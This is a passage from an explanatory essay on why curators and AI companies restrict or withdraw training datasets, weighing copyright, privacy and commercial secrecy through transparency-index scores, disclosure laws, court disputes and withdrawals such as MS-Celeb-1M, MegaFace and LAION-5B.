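PASS can also be roughly compared with two face datasets, Diversity in Faces and MegaFace. All three drew on YFCC100M and its Creative Commons licences, so copyright was a similar obstacle for each. IBM limited Diversity in Faces to verified researchers, and both face datasets later disappeared, while Asano and colleagues made PASS publicly available. This suggests that the people in the pictures, not copyright, explain the difference in access. But the three datasets had different purposes. Harvey also found that FairFace and FFHQ, which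 contain openly licensed faces too, were still available in 2022, so the presence of faces alone is not enough to make a curator restrict a dataset.

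## The view that secrecy and fear of lawsuits matter more than either

Most large AI companies do not publish a list of the websites they scraped, even though such a list would not distribute anyone's pictures or show anyone's face. People who hold the secrecy view argue that the companies withhold it to keep useful information from competitors and evidence from people who might sue.

### Restricting copies and restricting knowledge

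A curator who withholds image files to comply with copyright can still reveal where the images came from, as RedCaps does by publishing links to pictures on Reddit. A company that wants to hide possible infringement has to withhold the links and the names of its sources too, because a photographer could use them to discover that the company had copied their work.

LAION took a legal risk by publishing its links, because anyone could search them for their own pictures. Kneschke sued over one picture. In the United States, where damages can be awarded for each work, a detailed list would also help claimants count the works. A company may therefore prefer to say nothing about a dataset even if it believes its copying was lawful.

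Companies also withhold information about their datasets to protect it from competitors. According to the law firm Goodwin, in *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), many companies regard their choice of datasets and their methods of cleaning them as the "secret recipe" of their models. Developers spend heavily on finding out which data works best, and a competitor who learned this from them would save much of that expense. According to Sokhansanj, in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (2026), the law generally protects such information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. On this reasoning, a company could claim a trade secret in its selection of photographs even if other people own all of them.

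### The reasons developers give

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is an early and prominent example. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model on publicly available data, such as internet data, and on data licensed from other companies, but gave no further details of how it had built the dataset. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models, and did not give copyright or privacy as a reason.

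OpenAI also withheld the model's size, its hardware and its training method. Copyright in other people's work can't explain those omissions, but competition could. Because OpenAI cited both competition and safety, its statement does not show whether either concern would have been enough on its own.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual assessment of how much developers disclose about their main models, records the reasons other companies gave. Anthropic disclosed nothing for 27 of the 100 items, describing the information as proprietary and saying that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google said that it withheld details of its training data to guard against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in sources that a developer is likely to use. It cited trade secrets for other items,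 such as computing power and model design.

None of these companies said it was afraid of being sued, but saying so would have suggested that it had something to hide. Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and note that Anthropic settled one, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Their view about disclosure is an interpretation of the companies' incentives.

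### What companies disclose about training data

The December 2025 edition of the index covers 13 companies and their flagship models as of May 2025. Twelve of its items concern data acquisition, such as which public datasets a company used, what it licensed and whether it trained on its users' data. Another five concern data properties: size, languages, subject areas, whether any outsider has direct access to the data, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone else to recreate it. The table gives the percentage of items in each group that each company disclosed.

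| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Midjourney, whose product generates images, disclosed none of the 17 items, so a photographer could not have learned from its public documents whether it had trained on their work.

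Some low scores may partly reflect how the researchers gathered the information. They had to prepare the reports for six companies themselves, including Midjourney, Anthropic and xAI, and those reports tended to score about half as much as the ones companies wrote. But OpenAI wrote its own report and still disclosed only one of the 12 items on data acquisition. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. The average score across all 100 items also fell, from 58 to 41, but the researchers had made many of the items stricter.

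AI21 Labs's scores fit a concern about competition better than a fear of lawsuits. The company disclosed nearly everything about how it acquired its data, which is the information a claimant would want most. It disclosed nothing about the data's size or composition, which would be more useful to a competitor, though in 2024 it had reported a size of 1.2 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

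What companies disclose about licensed data supports the same conclusion. A company that has paid for material has little reason to fear a copyright claim over it, but only IBM named its licensed sources. The others may be hiding theirs from competitors, or their contracts may require confidentiality.

The motives of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are harder to infer, because these companies let anyone download their models but reveal little about the training data. They may consider the data more valuable than the model, or they may worry that describing it would invite lawsuits, and the scores are consistent with both explanations.

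IBM is the main counterexample. It faces the same copyright law and also has competitors, yet it disclosed every item about its data. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies have a real choice about disclosure. They also suggest that IBM has a commercial reason to be open, because business customers take on some of a model's risks and want to know what went into it. In its advertising, IBM warns these customers that other companies have trained models on pirated data.

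If so, commercial interest can lead one company to publish what another hides. That makes the secrecy view more plausible but also harder to test, because its supporters can attribute both publishing and withholding to self-interest.

### What disclosure laws demand

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* quotes the Act as saying that the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", while taking trade secrets into account. According to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*, companies use the template to report the types and amounts of data and list their sources, including public datasets, licensed data,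 scraped websites and user data. They must also describe how they respected copyright holders' reservations of rights and removed illegal content.

Slaughter and May's *Just in time* notes that rights holders had wanted to find out where developers had used their works. The summary gives them only some of this information. The lawyers Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025) describe it in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* as "transparency in aggregate rather than precision in detail". A photographer might learn that a company used a certain public dataset, but the company does not have to list individual pictures.

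The duty began on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to check compliance and order corrections, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual revenue, whichever is greater. IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53* reports that companies had asked for more time, but EU lawmakers kept the August 2026 date when they revised other parts of the Act. The Commission does not plan to audit the training content itself, so it may not notice if a company leaves a source out.

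California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted material or personal information. The law applies to systems released since January 2022. Unlike the EU's Act, it has no provision on trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*. But it does not define "high-level", so companies have had to decide how much to reveal.

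Goodwin found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a specific dataset. Both listed broad categories, such as public data, data from partners and users, and synthetic (computer-generated) data. A critic in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* called Anthropic's statement "maximally vague". OpenAI acknowledged using data that "may be protected by copyright", and both companies said their data may include personal information, but neither gave photographers, or the people they photograph, a way to check whether they are affected.

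Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 to block AB 2013, the state's law on disclosing generative AI training data. xAI called the law a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that gives competitors a roadmap, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The company argues that forcing it to reveal trade secrets would take its property without compensation, and that compelling it to speak violates the First Amendment. In its appeal, it added that even a partial list of sources could show competitors what data to collect.

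California replies that the summaries are factual statements that help consumers choose between products. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) quotes the attorney general as calling them "classic commercial speech". The state also argues that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a campaign group's page on the case, objects that xAI is claiming secrecy over personal data and copyrighted works that it obtained from other people. That objection is stronger against hiding which works xAI took than against hiding how it filtered and combined them, since the filtering and combining were xAI's own work.

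On 4 March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an appeals court heard xAI's challenge to the refusal on 18 November and had published no decision by 28 November. The duty to publish remains in effect, and xAI has posted its own summary, which also names only broad categories. Sokhansanj argues that if California accepts such general summaries, xAI will find it harder to show that complying would expose anything valuable.

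### Privacy as an objection in a copyright case

OpenAI has cited privacy to resist disclosure in a copyright dispute. The New York Times, the Chicago Tribune and many authors accuse it of training ChatGPT on their works without permission, in a federal case in New York that combines 16 lawsuits. The plaintiffs wanted records of users' conversations with ChatGPT, which might show it reproducing their work. These logs record the model's output and do not list its training data.

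The dispute began in 2025, when Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs, including chats that users had deleted. According to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*, OpenAI objected that this would force it to abandon "long-standing privacy norms". District Judge Sidney Stein rejected the objection, suggesting that OpenAI's user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings.

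The parties next argued over a random sample of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' works. It said the others were irrelevant and that producing them would invade its users' privacy. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reports that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, warned that the order ignored longstanding privacy standards.

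Wang ordered OpenAI on 7 November 2025 to produce the whole sample, and refused on 2 December to reconsider. Conversations that did not involve the plaintiffs' works could still matter to OpenAI's fair use defence, and the logs were also relevant to its claim that the Times had manipulated evidence. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang found three safeguards sufficient to protect users: the sample was a small part of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited how the parties could use the material.

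Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026, finding it "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles. At that point Wang had not ruled on the plaintiffs' request to penalise OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

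Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued that a company that really cared about privacy would not have collected all this data. The court order to preserve logs only partly answers his criticism, because OpenAI had kept many older conversations before the order.

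But users had a real interest in privacy, whatever OpenAI's motive. People tell chatbots private things, and conversations can identify someone even without a name attached. OpenAI's proposal would have exposed fewer of these conversations and given the plaintiffs less evidence, so OpenAI could have made it either to protect users or to win the case.

OpenAI also objected that most of the logs had nothing to do with the case, so it would probably have resisted producing them even if every user had consented. Privacy was therefore probably not its only reason. The courts did not have to decide whether OpenAI was sincere, because they found the safeguards adequate.

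### Groups with nothing to sell

One objection to the secrecy view is that university and other research groups also restrict data, often without a product to protect. Examples include the withdrawn DukeMTMC footage, the collections of consenting participants' faces that may not be redistributed, and the film dataset by Asgarov and colleagues. We can't tell from the index how common such cases are, because it leaves out academic and nonprofit developers.

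Secrecy explains undisclosed commercial training data better than it explains restricted research datasets. Supporters of the secrecy view can reply that researchers also compete for publications and funding, and that universities can be sued. Both points are true, but they explain little about groups that describe their sources openly and withhold only the files. Those groups are restricting copying or protecting participants, while a company that will not name its sources is keeping others from knowing what it used.

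### Four questions that divide the views

The copyright, privacy and secrecy views give different answers to four questions:

1. Do the reasons curators state match what made them restrict their datasets? If they cite copyright but act only after complaints about faces, that supports the privacy view. If they hide their sources before anyone has complained, secrecy becomes more likely.
2. Do the restrictions protect the people they are meant to protect? A restriction that helps only the curator is weak evidence of concern for anyone else.
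3. How real is the copyright risk? If the law allows curators to copy and share scraped images, copyright is a poor reason to withhold them. If it does not, curators may need no other reason.
4. How real is the privacy risk? If privacy law covers scraped photographs of strangers, a photographer's permission is not enough to make a dataset lawful. If it mostly does not, curators who protect those strangers are probably acting on ethical grounds or to protect their reputation.

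## What authors say, and what made them withdraw datasets

Researchers who release a dataset usually describe it in a paper, so most stated reasons for restricting access should appear there. Reviews of these papers give a good idea of how often authors limit access, but much less information about why.

### What authors write

*A Systematic Review of NeurIPS Dataset Management Practices* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2024) examined 238 papers from the Datasets and Benchmarks track at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The sample included every dataset paper from 2021 and 2022, and 80 chosen at random from the 193 published in 2023. Two of the researchers read 30 papers to agree on a set of categories, then labelled the rest independently and checked each other's work.

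Anyone could download most of the datasets without approval. Their authors put them on personal or laboratory websites (44 papers), the research archive Zenodo (34), the code-sharing site GitHub (33) or Google Drive (32). Only 20 papers, about 8%, described a dataset whose makers reviewed each request by hand. Some did so because the material was sensitive, as with health records, and others to prevent misuse, as with deepfakes and satellite imagery. Wu and colleagues give no examples involving copyright.

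Copyright mattered more when authors chose a licence or decided how to release a dataset. One team put a licence on its clips from the video platform Kuaishou, on the advice of the company's lawyers, but said it could not license its YouTube clips because it did not own them. Other authors published links instead of files, which Wu and colleagues describe as a way to "circumvent the copyright issue". The researchers found no explicit licence for 36 papers, though a table in the same study gives the number as 30.

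Authors raised ethical concerns in 96 of the papers (40%). They often mentioned privacy, by which they usually meant removing personal details. One team said it would check its images by hand for faces and number plates before publishing them. Wu and colleagues found little discussion of consent, or of what dataset makers owe the people whose data they use.

This evidence suggests that copyright influences the form and licence of a dataset, while authors who screen applicants tend to worry about sensitive content or misuse. But a team that had decided against sharing its data would have had little reason to submit a paper to a track that exists to publish datasets, so the 8% applies only to datasets that somebody wanted to release.

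Research on disability and ageing gives better evidence about data that researchers keep to themselves. Kamikubo, Dwivedi and Kacorri (2021), in *Sharing Practices for Datasets Related to Accessibility and Aging*, spent about two years looking for datasets of photographs, video, voice recordings or other data from disabled and older people. They found 137, dating from 1984 to 2020. Anyone could download 52, and another 27 were available on request. The researchers found no information about sharing for the remaining 58.

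Those 58 included all eight datasets about developmental and learning disabilities, which other people may not notice unless someone discloses them. Many of the unshared datasets also involved children, whose parents would have to agree to the release of a video. Removing names may not be enough to hide participants' identities, because these communities are small. For example, Kamikubo and colleagues note that studies of how blind people find their way around typically report each participant's age, gender, eyesight and mobility aids. A reader who also knows where the researchers work could recognise a neighbour from those details.

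Consent is a more obvious obstacle to sharing this material than copyright. If a consent form promised that recordings would stay within the research team, or did not mention sharing, the team cannot simply publish them later. Copyright is unlikely to be an obstacle for most of the material, because researchers generally collected it directly from participants.

Kamikubo and colleagues did not ask the makers of the 58 datasets why they had not shared them. They suggest sensitivity, consent and the risk of identification as possible reasons, based on an earlier survey of human-computer interaction researchers. Some of the teams may never have thought about sharing, and others might send their data to anyone who asked.

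Neither review counted how many authors cited copyright and how many cited privacy, so their figures cannot show which reason is more common, or whether authors have cited copyright more often as AI companies have faced more lawsuits. Even a careful count would leave out authors who gave no reason, and the reasons authors give may not be their real ones.

### What dataset creators say in interviews

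Interviews can reveal concerns that never appear in a paper. For *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) interviewed 18 dataset creators in the summer of 2022. When they made their datasets, twelve of the creators worked at universities, four at nonprofits and two at companies. Their projects included LAION-5B; C4, a large collection of web text; and YFCC100M, the Flickr collection used to build MegaFace and Diversity in Faces. Another 29 people were contacted but did not take part, and they may have thought less about these problems or been less willing to discuss them.

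Most of the 18 had run into questions of privacy and consent, sometimes only after release, when people criticised the dataset or asked them to remove personal data. A creator of YFCC100M said the team probably should have dealt with privacy concerns but "only addressed them legally." The team seems more likely to have assumed that it only had to check the law than to have mistaken a photographer's licence for the consent of the people photographed.

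The creators disagreed about whether publishing something online amounts to consent. A LAION developer said that "whatever you crawl publicly is publicly available". A creator of C4 replied, in effect, that people who post something online do not necessarily intend a language model to train on it and perhaps memorise it forever.

Some creators also said they published links instead of files for the sake of the people in the data, who could remove a picture from the dataset by deleting it from the original website. Wu and colleagues attribute the same practice to copyright, and a curator could sincerely have both reasons.

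One restriction that creators described was meant to protect people's physical safety, rather than copyright, commercial advantage or the privacy of anyone recognisable in the images. Julien Cornebise had worked on a dataset of satellite images of refugee camps and destroyed villages in Darfur, Sudan. The team never released it, because no good map of the area existed and an armed group might have used the images to find the villages.

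Orr and Crawford also quote Amir Zamir, who worked on two computer-vision datasets, as saying that admitting a dataset's flaws makes rejection more likely, because reviewers "would just look at limitations" and paste them into their reviews. If other authors share this fear, papers probably understate problems with copyright and consent.

Zamir added that, in his experience, creators rarely retire datasets unless they have to because of copyright, inappropriate content or something similar.

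### What happened before each withdrawal

The timing of a withdrawal can help test the reason a curator gives for it. If a company deletes a dataset days after a critical newspaper article, the article is a likely cause even if the company says otherwise. In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) compared the timing with the stated reason for several well-known datasets. ("Deprecating" a dataset means retiring it and telling people to stop using it.) The table includes four of their cases and two others.

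| Dataset | What came first | Reason given | What the curator did |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Celeb-1M: 10 million face images | An investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, then a Financial Times report | "the research challenge is over" | Deleted it in 2019, with no explanation on the website |
| DukeMTMC: campus surveillance footage | The same investigation, then an inquiry by Duke University | None on the website; a letter to the student newspaper admitted departing from ethics guidance | Deleted it in 2019 |
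| Brainwash: webcam footage of a café | The same investigation and news report | A request from one of the authors | Removed it in 2019 |
| Tiny Images: 79 million small pictures | An audit by Prabhu and Birhane | Offensive content that could not all be found | Withdrew it in 2020 and asked users to delete their copies |
| MegaFace: 4.7 million faces | A New York Times investigation | Goals met, and upkeep would be a burden | Stopped distributing it in 2020 and said so on the website |
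| LAION-5B: 5.85 billion links | A Stanford study that found suspected child abuse imagery | "an abundance of caution" | Withdrew it in December 2023 and reissued it in August 2024 |

The difference between what was said about a dataset and what happened is largest for MS-Celeb-1M. Microsoft published it in 2016 under a name that suggested the people in it were celebrities, but Harvey found journalists and academics in it, including Shoshana Zuboff, the author of *Surveillance Capitalism*. The Irish Times' *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*, a reprint of a Financial Times report, quotes the technology writer Adam Greenfield, who was also in the dataset: "there is no way in which I've ceded my right to privacy".

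Microsoft said it had taken the site down because the research challenge was over, and that the employee who ran the site had since left the company. But Peng, Mathur and Narayanan point out in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* that the end of a challenge is not a common reason to delete a dataset, and that the removal came within days of the second of two critical reports.

Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, told the newspaper that Microsoft's lawyers had probably worried that the company had no legal basis under the GDPR for processing people's faces. Microsoft said it was not aware of any such problem. Veale was speculating, but if he was right, privacy and the fear of legal action both explain the withdrawal.

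MegaFace ended in a similar way. *How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*, a New York Times investigation reposted by IGPA, begins with a mother in Evanston, Illinois, who uploaded pictures of her children to Flickr in 2005 and then largely forgot about the account. Years later, the children's faces were in MegaFace. An Illinois law lets people sue over biometric data, such as measurements of faces. Biometric Update explained that the photographs' licences allowed sharing, but that a company could still be sued for running face-recognition software on pictures of Illinois residents.

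Exposing.ai's page on *MegaFace* reports that the dataset drew on 3.3 million photographs, 69% of which had licences forbidding commercial use. All of them required credit to the photographer, which MegaFace did not give. These copyright problems had existed since the dataset's release in 2016, but the University of Washington went on distributing it for years. It was withdrawn only after attention to the people in the pictures had grown.

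Microsoft and the University of Washington both explained withdrawing their datasets by saying, more or less, that the work was finished. Neither blamed copyright, although a pretext would have been useful in both cases and the reason they gave may have been one. This counts against the idea that curators use copyright as a pretext when they are worried about privacy.

The reason given for withdrawing a dataset can also become the accepted explanation. Chen and colleagues write that MS-Celeb-1M was withdrawn because of a dispute over portrait rights, and MegaFace because its competition had ended. A reader relying on their paper would think the two cases had little in common.

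DukeMTMC is the clearest example of a dataset withdrawn over privacy and consent. The researchers filmed the campus themselves, so they presumably had no outside photographer's rights to consider. In a letter to the Duke Chronicle, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), one of its creators explained that the team had put up posters at every entrance to the recording area, with contact details for anyone who wanted their data erased. Nobody asked for this, but the team had departed from the ethics board's guidance by filming outdoors and by "making the data available without protections". The team should have restricted access from the start, and the dataset was withdrawn partly because they had not.

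The letter also says that the team had never worked on face recognition and had no interest in identifying anyone. But other researchers used the footage to build a dataset for person re-identification (recognising the same person in pictures from different cameras), and that dataset became much more popular than the original.

The stated reason for withdrawing Tiny Images largely matches what triggered the withdrawal. Its creators had collected the pictures from search engines and labelled them automatically. According to VentureBeat, the labels included racist slurs and terms such as "rape suspect", and some of the pictures had been taken up women's skirts without their consent. The creators apologised and explained, in a statement quoted by TNW (2020), that the pictures were so small (32 by 32 pixels) that even checking them by hand would not guarantee the removal of every offensive one.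 Prabhu and Birhane had also criticised the lack of consent from the people shown, but the reasons Luccioni and colleagues record concern offensive content and the creators' values.

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), the Stanford study, searched LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The researchers compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse images, and used software to look for similar ones. 404 Media reported that they found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside experts confirmed 1,008. LAION took down both LAION-5B and the smaller LAION-400M, although it stressed in its statement (LAION, 2023) that its datasets contained only links and no images.

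On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) announced Re-LAION-5B, a new version it prepared with the Stanford researchers and two child-protection organisations. According to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*, LAION removed 2,236 links.

LAION published the new version once the known abuse links were gone, even though it still pointed to copyrighted photographs and pictures of strangers, and Kneschke's copyright suit was still before the German courts. This is close to a test in which one concern is removed to see whether the restriction remains. Illegal content was therefore the reason for the withdrawal, and neither copyright nor ordinary privacy concerns were enough to keep the dataset offline.

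### Do faces and copyrighted works meet different ends?

Two well-known withdrawals followed complaints from copyright owners, but none of the six in the table did. Books3 was a collection of nearly 200,000 books, many still in copyright. The website hosting it removed it in 2023 after Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, complained. WebVid-10M consisted of captions and links for about 10 million stock-video clips. Its makers stopped distributing it in 2024 after the stock agency Shutterstock objected.

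This suggests that face datasets (MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, Brainwash and MegaFace) are withdrawn under pressure from journalists and privacy critics, while datasets of books and stock videos (Books3 and WebVid-10M) are withdrawn under pressure from the companies and groups that represent the owners. The earlier evidence about feature films also fits this pattern.

Tiny Images and LAION-5B don't fit the pattern. Both were general collections of web pictures, and they were withdrawn after academic researchers found offensive or illegal content in them. HRT Transgender, a dataset of links to YouTube videos of people undergoing hormone therapy, doesn't fit easily either. Luccioni and colleagues report that an article in The Verge criticised its makers for not asking the video creators' permission. People who film themselves can have both a copyright claim and a privacy claim, so this complaint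 isn't clearly about one or the other. The lead researcher answered that the dataset contained only links, that he had never shared it commercially, and that he had stopped giving access to it three years earlier.

The pattern may depend as much on who can complain as on what the datasets contain. Shutterstock sells licences for its clips, knows which ones it represents and can send a legal demand. The people in MS-Celeb-1M did not know they were in it until the Financial Times contacted them. They depended on journalists and researchers to find the dataset and draw attention to it, so press coverage unsurprisingly came before the withdrawal.

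Timing also complicates the comparison, because the face datasets disappeared in 2019 and 2020 and the two copyright cases came in 2023 and 2024. By then, generative AI had given owners of books and videos a stronger commercial reason to object. As late as 2022, Luccioni and colleagues wrote that copyright claims against providers of image datasets had yet to succeed, especially in the United States. Curators may simply have had less to fear from copyright owners in 2019 and 2020.

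The face dataset withdrawals are also not independent of each other. Peng and colleagues trace those of MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC, Brainwash and another face dataset, VGGFace2, to the same investigation by Harvey and LaPlace. If the two had looked for copyright infringement instead, the list of famous withdrawals might look quite different.

Withdrawals are a biased sample in a more basic way, because curators can withdraw only what they have already released. They show who complained and which complaints curators found hard to ignore, but not why Google and Facebook never released their private collections of faces, since outsiders had no opportunity to examine those pictures and object. The sample probably also misses quiet withdrawals, because researchers may never hear of a dataset that a curator took down after a rights holder complained privately. Zamir's remark that copyright problems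 force datasets offline suggests that this happens more often than the famous cases imply.

### How withdrawn datasets stay in use

Withdrawing a dataset does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. To find out what happens to those copies, Peng and colleagues listed 54 datasets for recognising faces or people and studied three in detail. They chose MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC because they were the most cited of the withdrawn datasets. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was still available and had the most citations per year of any dataset on the list.

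The researchers collected papers that cited the three datasets or their derivatives (copies, versions with new labels and models trained on the pictures). They then read a sample of 946 papers to see which had used the data. They knew they had missed some derivatives, so they treat their results as minimum figures.

Both datasets remained in use after they were withdrawn in 2019. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers, 54 published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or a derivative, and 73 used DukeMTMC or a derivative. If the sample was representative, the totals for that year would be roughly 270 and 365. Research takes time to publish, so some of these projects may have started before the withdrawals, but anyone could still get the data for a new project.

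Complete copies of MS-Celeb-1M were available on two public archives. Luccioni and colleagues found that someone had uploaded the dataset to one of them, Academic Torrents, less than two months after Microsoft deleted it. Five derived datasets also contained its original images. Peng and colleagues could not find a complete copy of DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still included its images.

Trained models can keep a dataset in use after it is withdrawn. The researchers found 21 GitHub repositories that offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, and 20 were still available after the withdrawal. Developers can use these models to benefit from the dataset without downloading any photographs. Microsoft had limited the dataset to non-commercial research, but only 3 of the 21 repositories included this restriction.

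Peng and colleagues also looked at online discussions about whether such limits apply to models. One commenter said almost everyone assumes they do not, because it would be "extremely inconvenient if they did". The researchers caution that this evidence is anecdotal, but it shows how a developer might ignore a restriction without feeling they had broken it.

Derivatives can also create new risks for the people shown. Of the 41 that Peng and colleagues identified, 21 made a new use possible, such as recognising people wearing masks. Seven added labels, which in some cases described a person's gender, race or attractiveness. Someone who had accepted the original use of their picture might reasonably have objected to these.

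The case for restricting a dataset can also become stronger after its release, as it did for Labeled Faces in the Wild when companies got much better at identifying the people in its pictures. When the dataset appeared in 2007, face recognition worked too poorly for most commercial uses. The best system's accuracy on one of its tests rose from 84.5% in 2010 to 99.9% by 2021. Commercial systems produced only 3 of the 38 results on the dataset's website before 2014, but 41 of the 49 after 2016. In 2019 its curators added a warning against using it to judge commercial products, which had no legal force.

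Vague notices probably led more people to keep using withdrawn datasets. After Microsoft deleted MS-Celeb-1M, the dataset's website contained only filler text, and DukeMTMC's website stopped loading. Duke's student newspaper published an apology, but it did not appear on any official page for the dataset, where a researcher in another country would have been more likely to see it. Neither curator clearly told people to stop using the data.

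Deleting the websites also removed the official copies of the licences. Microsoft's licence had banned sharing the dataset or its derivatives, so the withdrawal made it harder for users to find out that they were breaking its terms. A researcher who downloaded a derivative in 2020 might not have known that the original had been withdrawn, or why.

It is unclear how much difference a better notice would have made. Both withdrawn datasets that Peng and colleagues studied had poor notices, so the study had no well-announced withdrawal for comparison. Tiny Images offers a partial comparison. Its creators published a clear explanation and asked everyone to delete their copies, but Luccioni and colleagues found that people were still circulating and using it. Clear notices may persuade conscientious researchers, but other people can keep using their copies.

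### How curators could withdraw datasets better

Peng and colleagues argue that curators should keep looking after a dataset after releasing it. They recommend that licences state whether their conditions cover trained models, and that curators consider access requests individually when the risks are high. If a curator withdraws a dataset, the notice should be explicit and appear wherever copies or derivatives remain available. Conferences could help by requiring authors to check whether the data they used has been withdrawn.

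Some dataset creators told Peng and colleagues that making datasets is already undervalued, and that a duty to maintain them would discourage it further. The researchers accept that this is a real drawback and suggest that conferences should reward dataset work more. Otherwise, cautious teams may avoid the extra work by not releasing anything.

Luccioni and colleagues propose a standard report for every withdrawal. The curator would explain the reasons, describe how they will stop further use, say who may still see the data, set a timetable and allow appeals. Conferences would ask authors to confirm that they had not used withdrawn datasets. A permanent identifier, which only about 3% of computer-vision datasets had at the time, would let people track a dataset even if its website disappeared. A central register would list each dataset's current status.

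The proposal allows curators to keep some of the data they withdraw. Researchers may need a withdrawn dataset to find out why a system trained on it treats some people unfairly, and a court may need it as evidence. For example, a laboratory might withdraw six million pictures of faces but keep one copy. It could let approved researchers use the copy to study bias and refuse anyone who wants to train a face-recognition system. If anyone who applied with a university email address could previously download the pictures without saying what they were for, this would restrict access without ending it.

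If curators adopted these reports widely, researchers could count how often copyright, privacy and other concerns lead to withdrawals. But Luccioni and colleagues would let curators be less specific about legal reasons, because a full explanation might amount to admitting liability. This exception is understandable, but it would make the record least reliable in cases like MS-Celeb-1M, where the curator may have withdrawn the dataset for fear of being sued.

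## What each restriction protects: two audits of one image dataset

Curators often give a vague reason for a restriction, or none, but whom it protects can indicate what worries them. A restriction that protects photographers but not the people in their pictures suggests a concern about copyright, while one that hides people but leaves the rest of the picture open to copying suggests one about privacy.

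Researchers audited DataComp CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, twice in 2025, once for signs that owners objected to the use of their pictures and once for personal information. Three people worked on both audits, so the two are not fully independent.

### From a web archive to a table of links

Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, built CommonPool for a competition. Every entrant trained the same kind of model, and they competed to pick the best training examples from a shared pool. The pool therefore had to be very large and only lightly filtered. The team built it in six steps:

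1. Gather. They began with Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages, and used its snapshots from 2014 to November 2022.
2. Extract. Software collected the address of each image and its alt text, a short description that web pages provide for people who cannot see the picture. This text became the caption. Removing repeats left about 88 billion pairs.
3. Download. The team tried to download about 40 billion of the images and succeeded with 16.8 billion. Many of the other links were dead, and some sites limited the number of requests.
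4. Label. Programs computed features for each image and caption, scored them for explicit content, and recorded the coordinates of a box around every face they detected.
5. Filter. The team removed pairs with sexually explicit images or with obscene or threatening captions, about 19% of the total. They also removed near-copies of the pictures used to score the competition, which left 13.1 billion pairs.
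6. Publish. They chose 12.8 billion pairs at random and released a table. Each row gives an image's address, caption, original size, features and face coordinates, along with a digital fingerprint that shows whether the picture has changed since.

To use CommonPool, a researcher runs a program that downloads each picture and blurs the area inside each face box. By mid-2025 people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions more than 2 million times, and each of them had to scrape the same websites for the pictures.

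None of the filters checked who owned a picture, what licence it had, or whether the people in it had agreed to its use.

### Signs that owners objected

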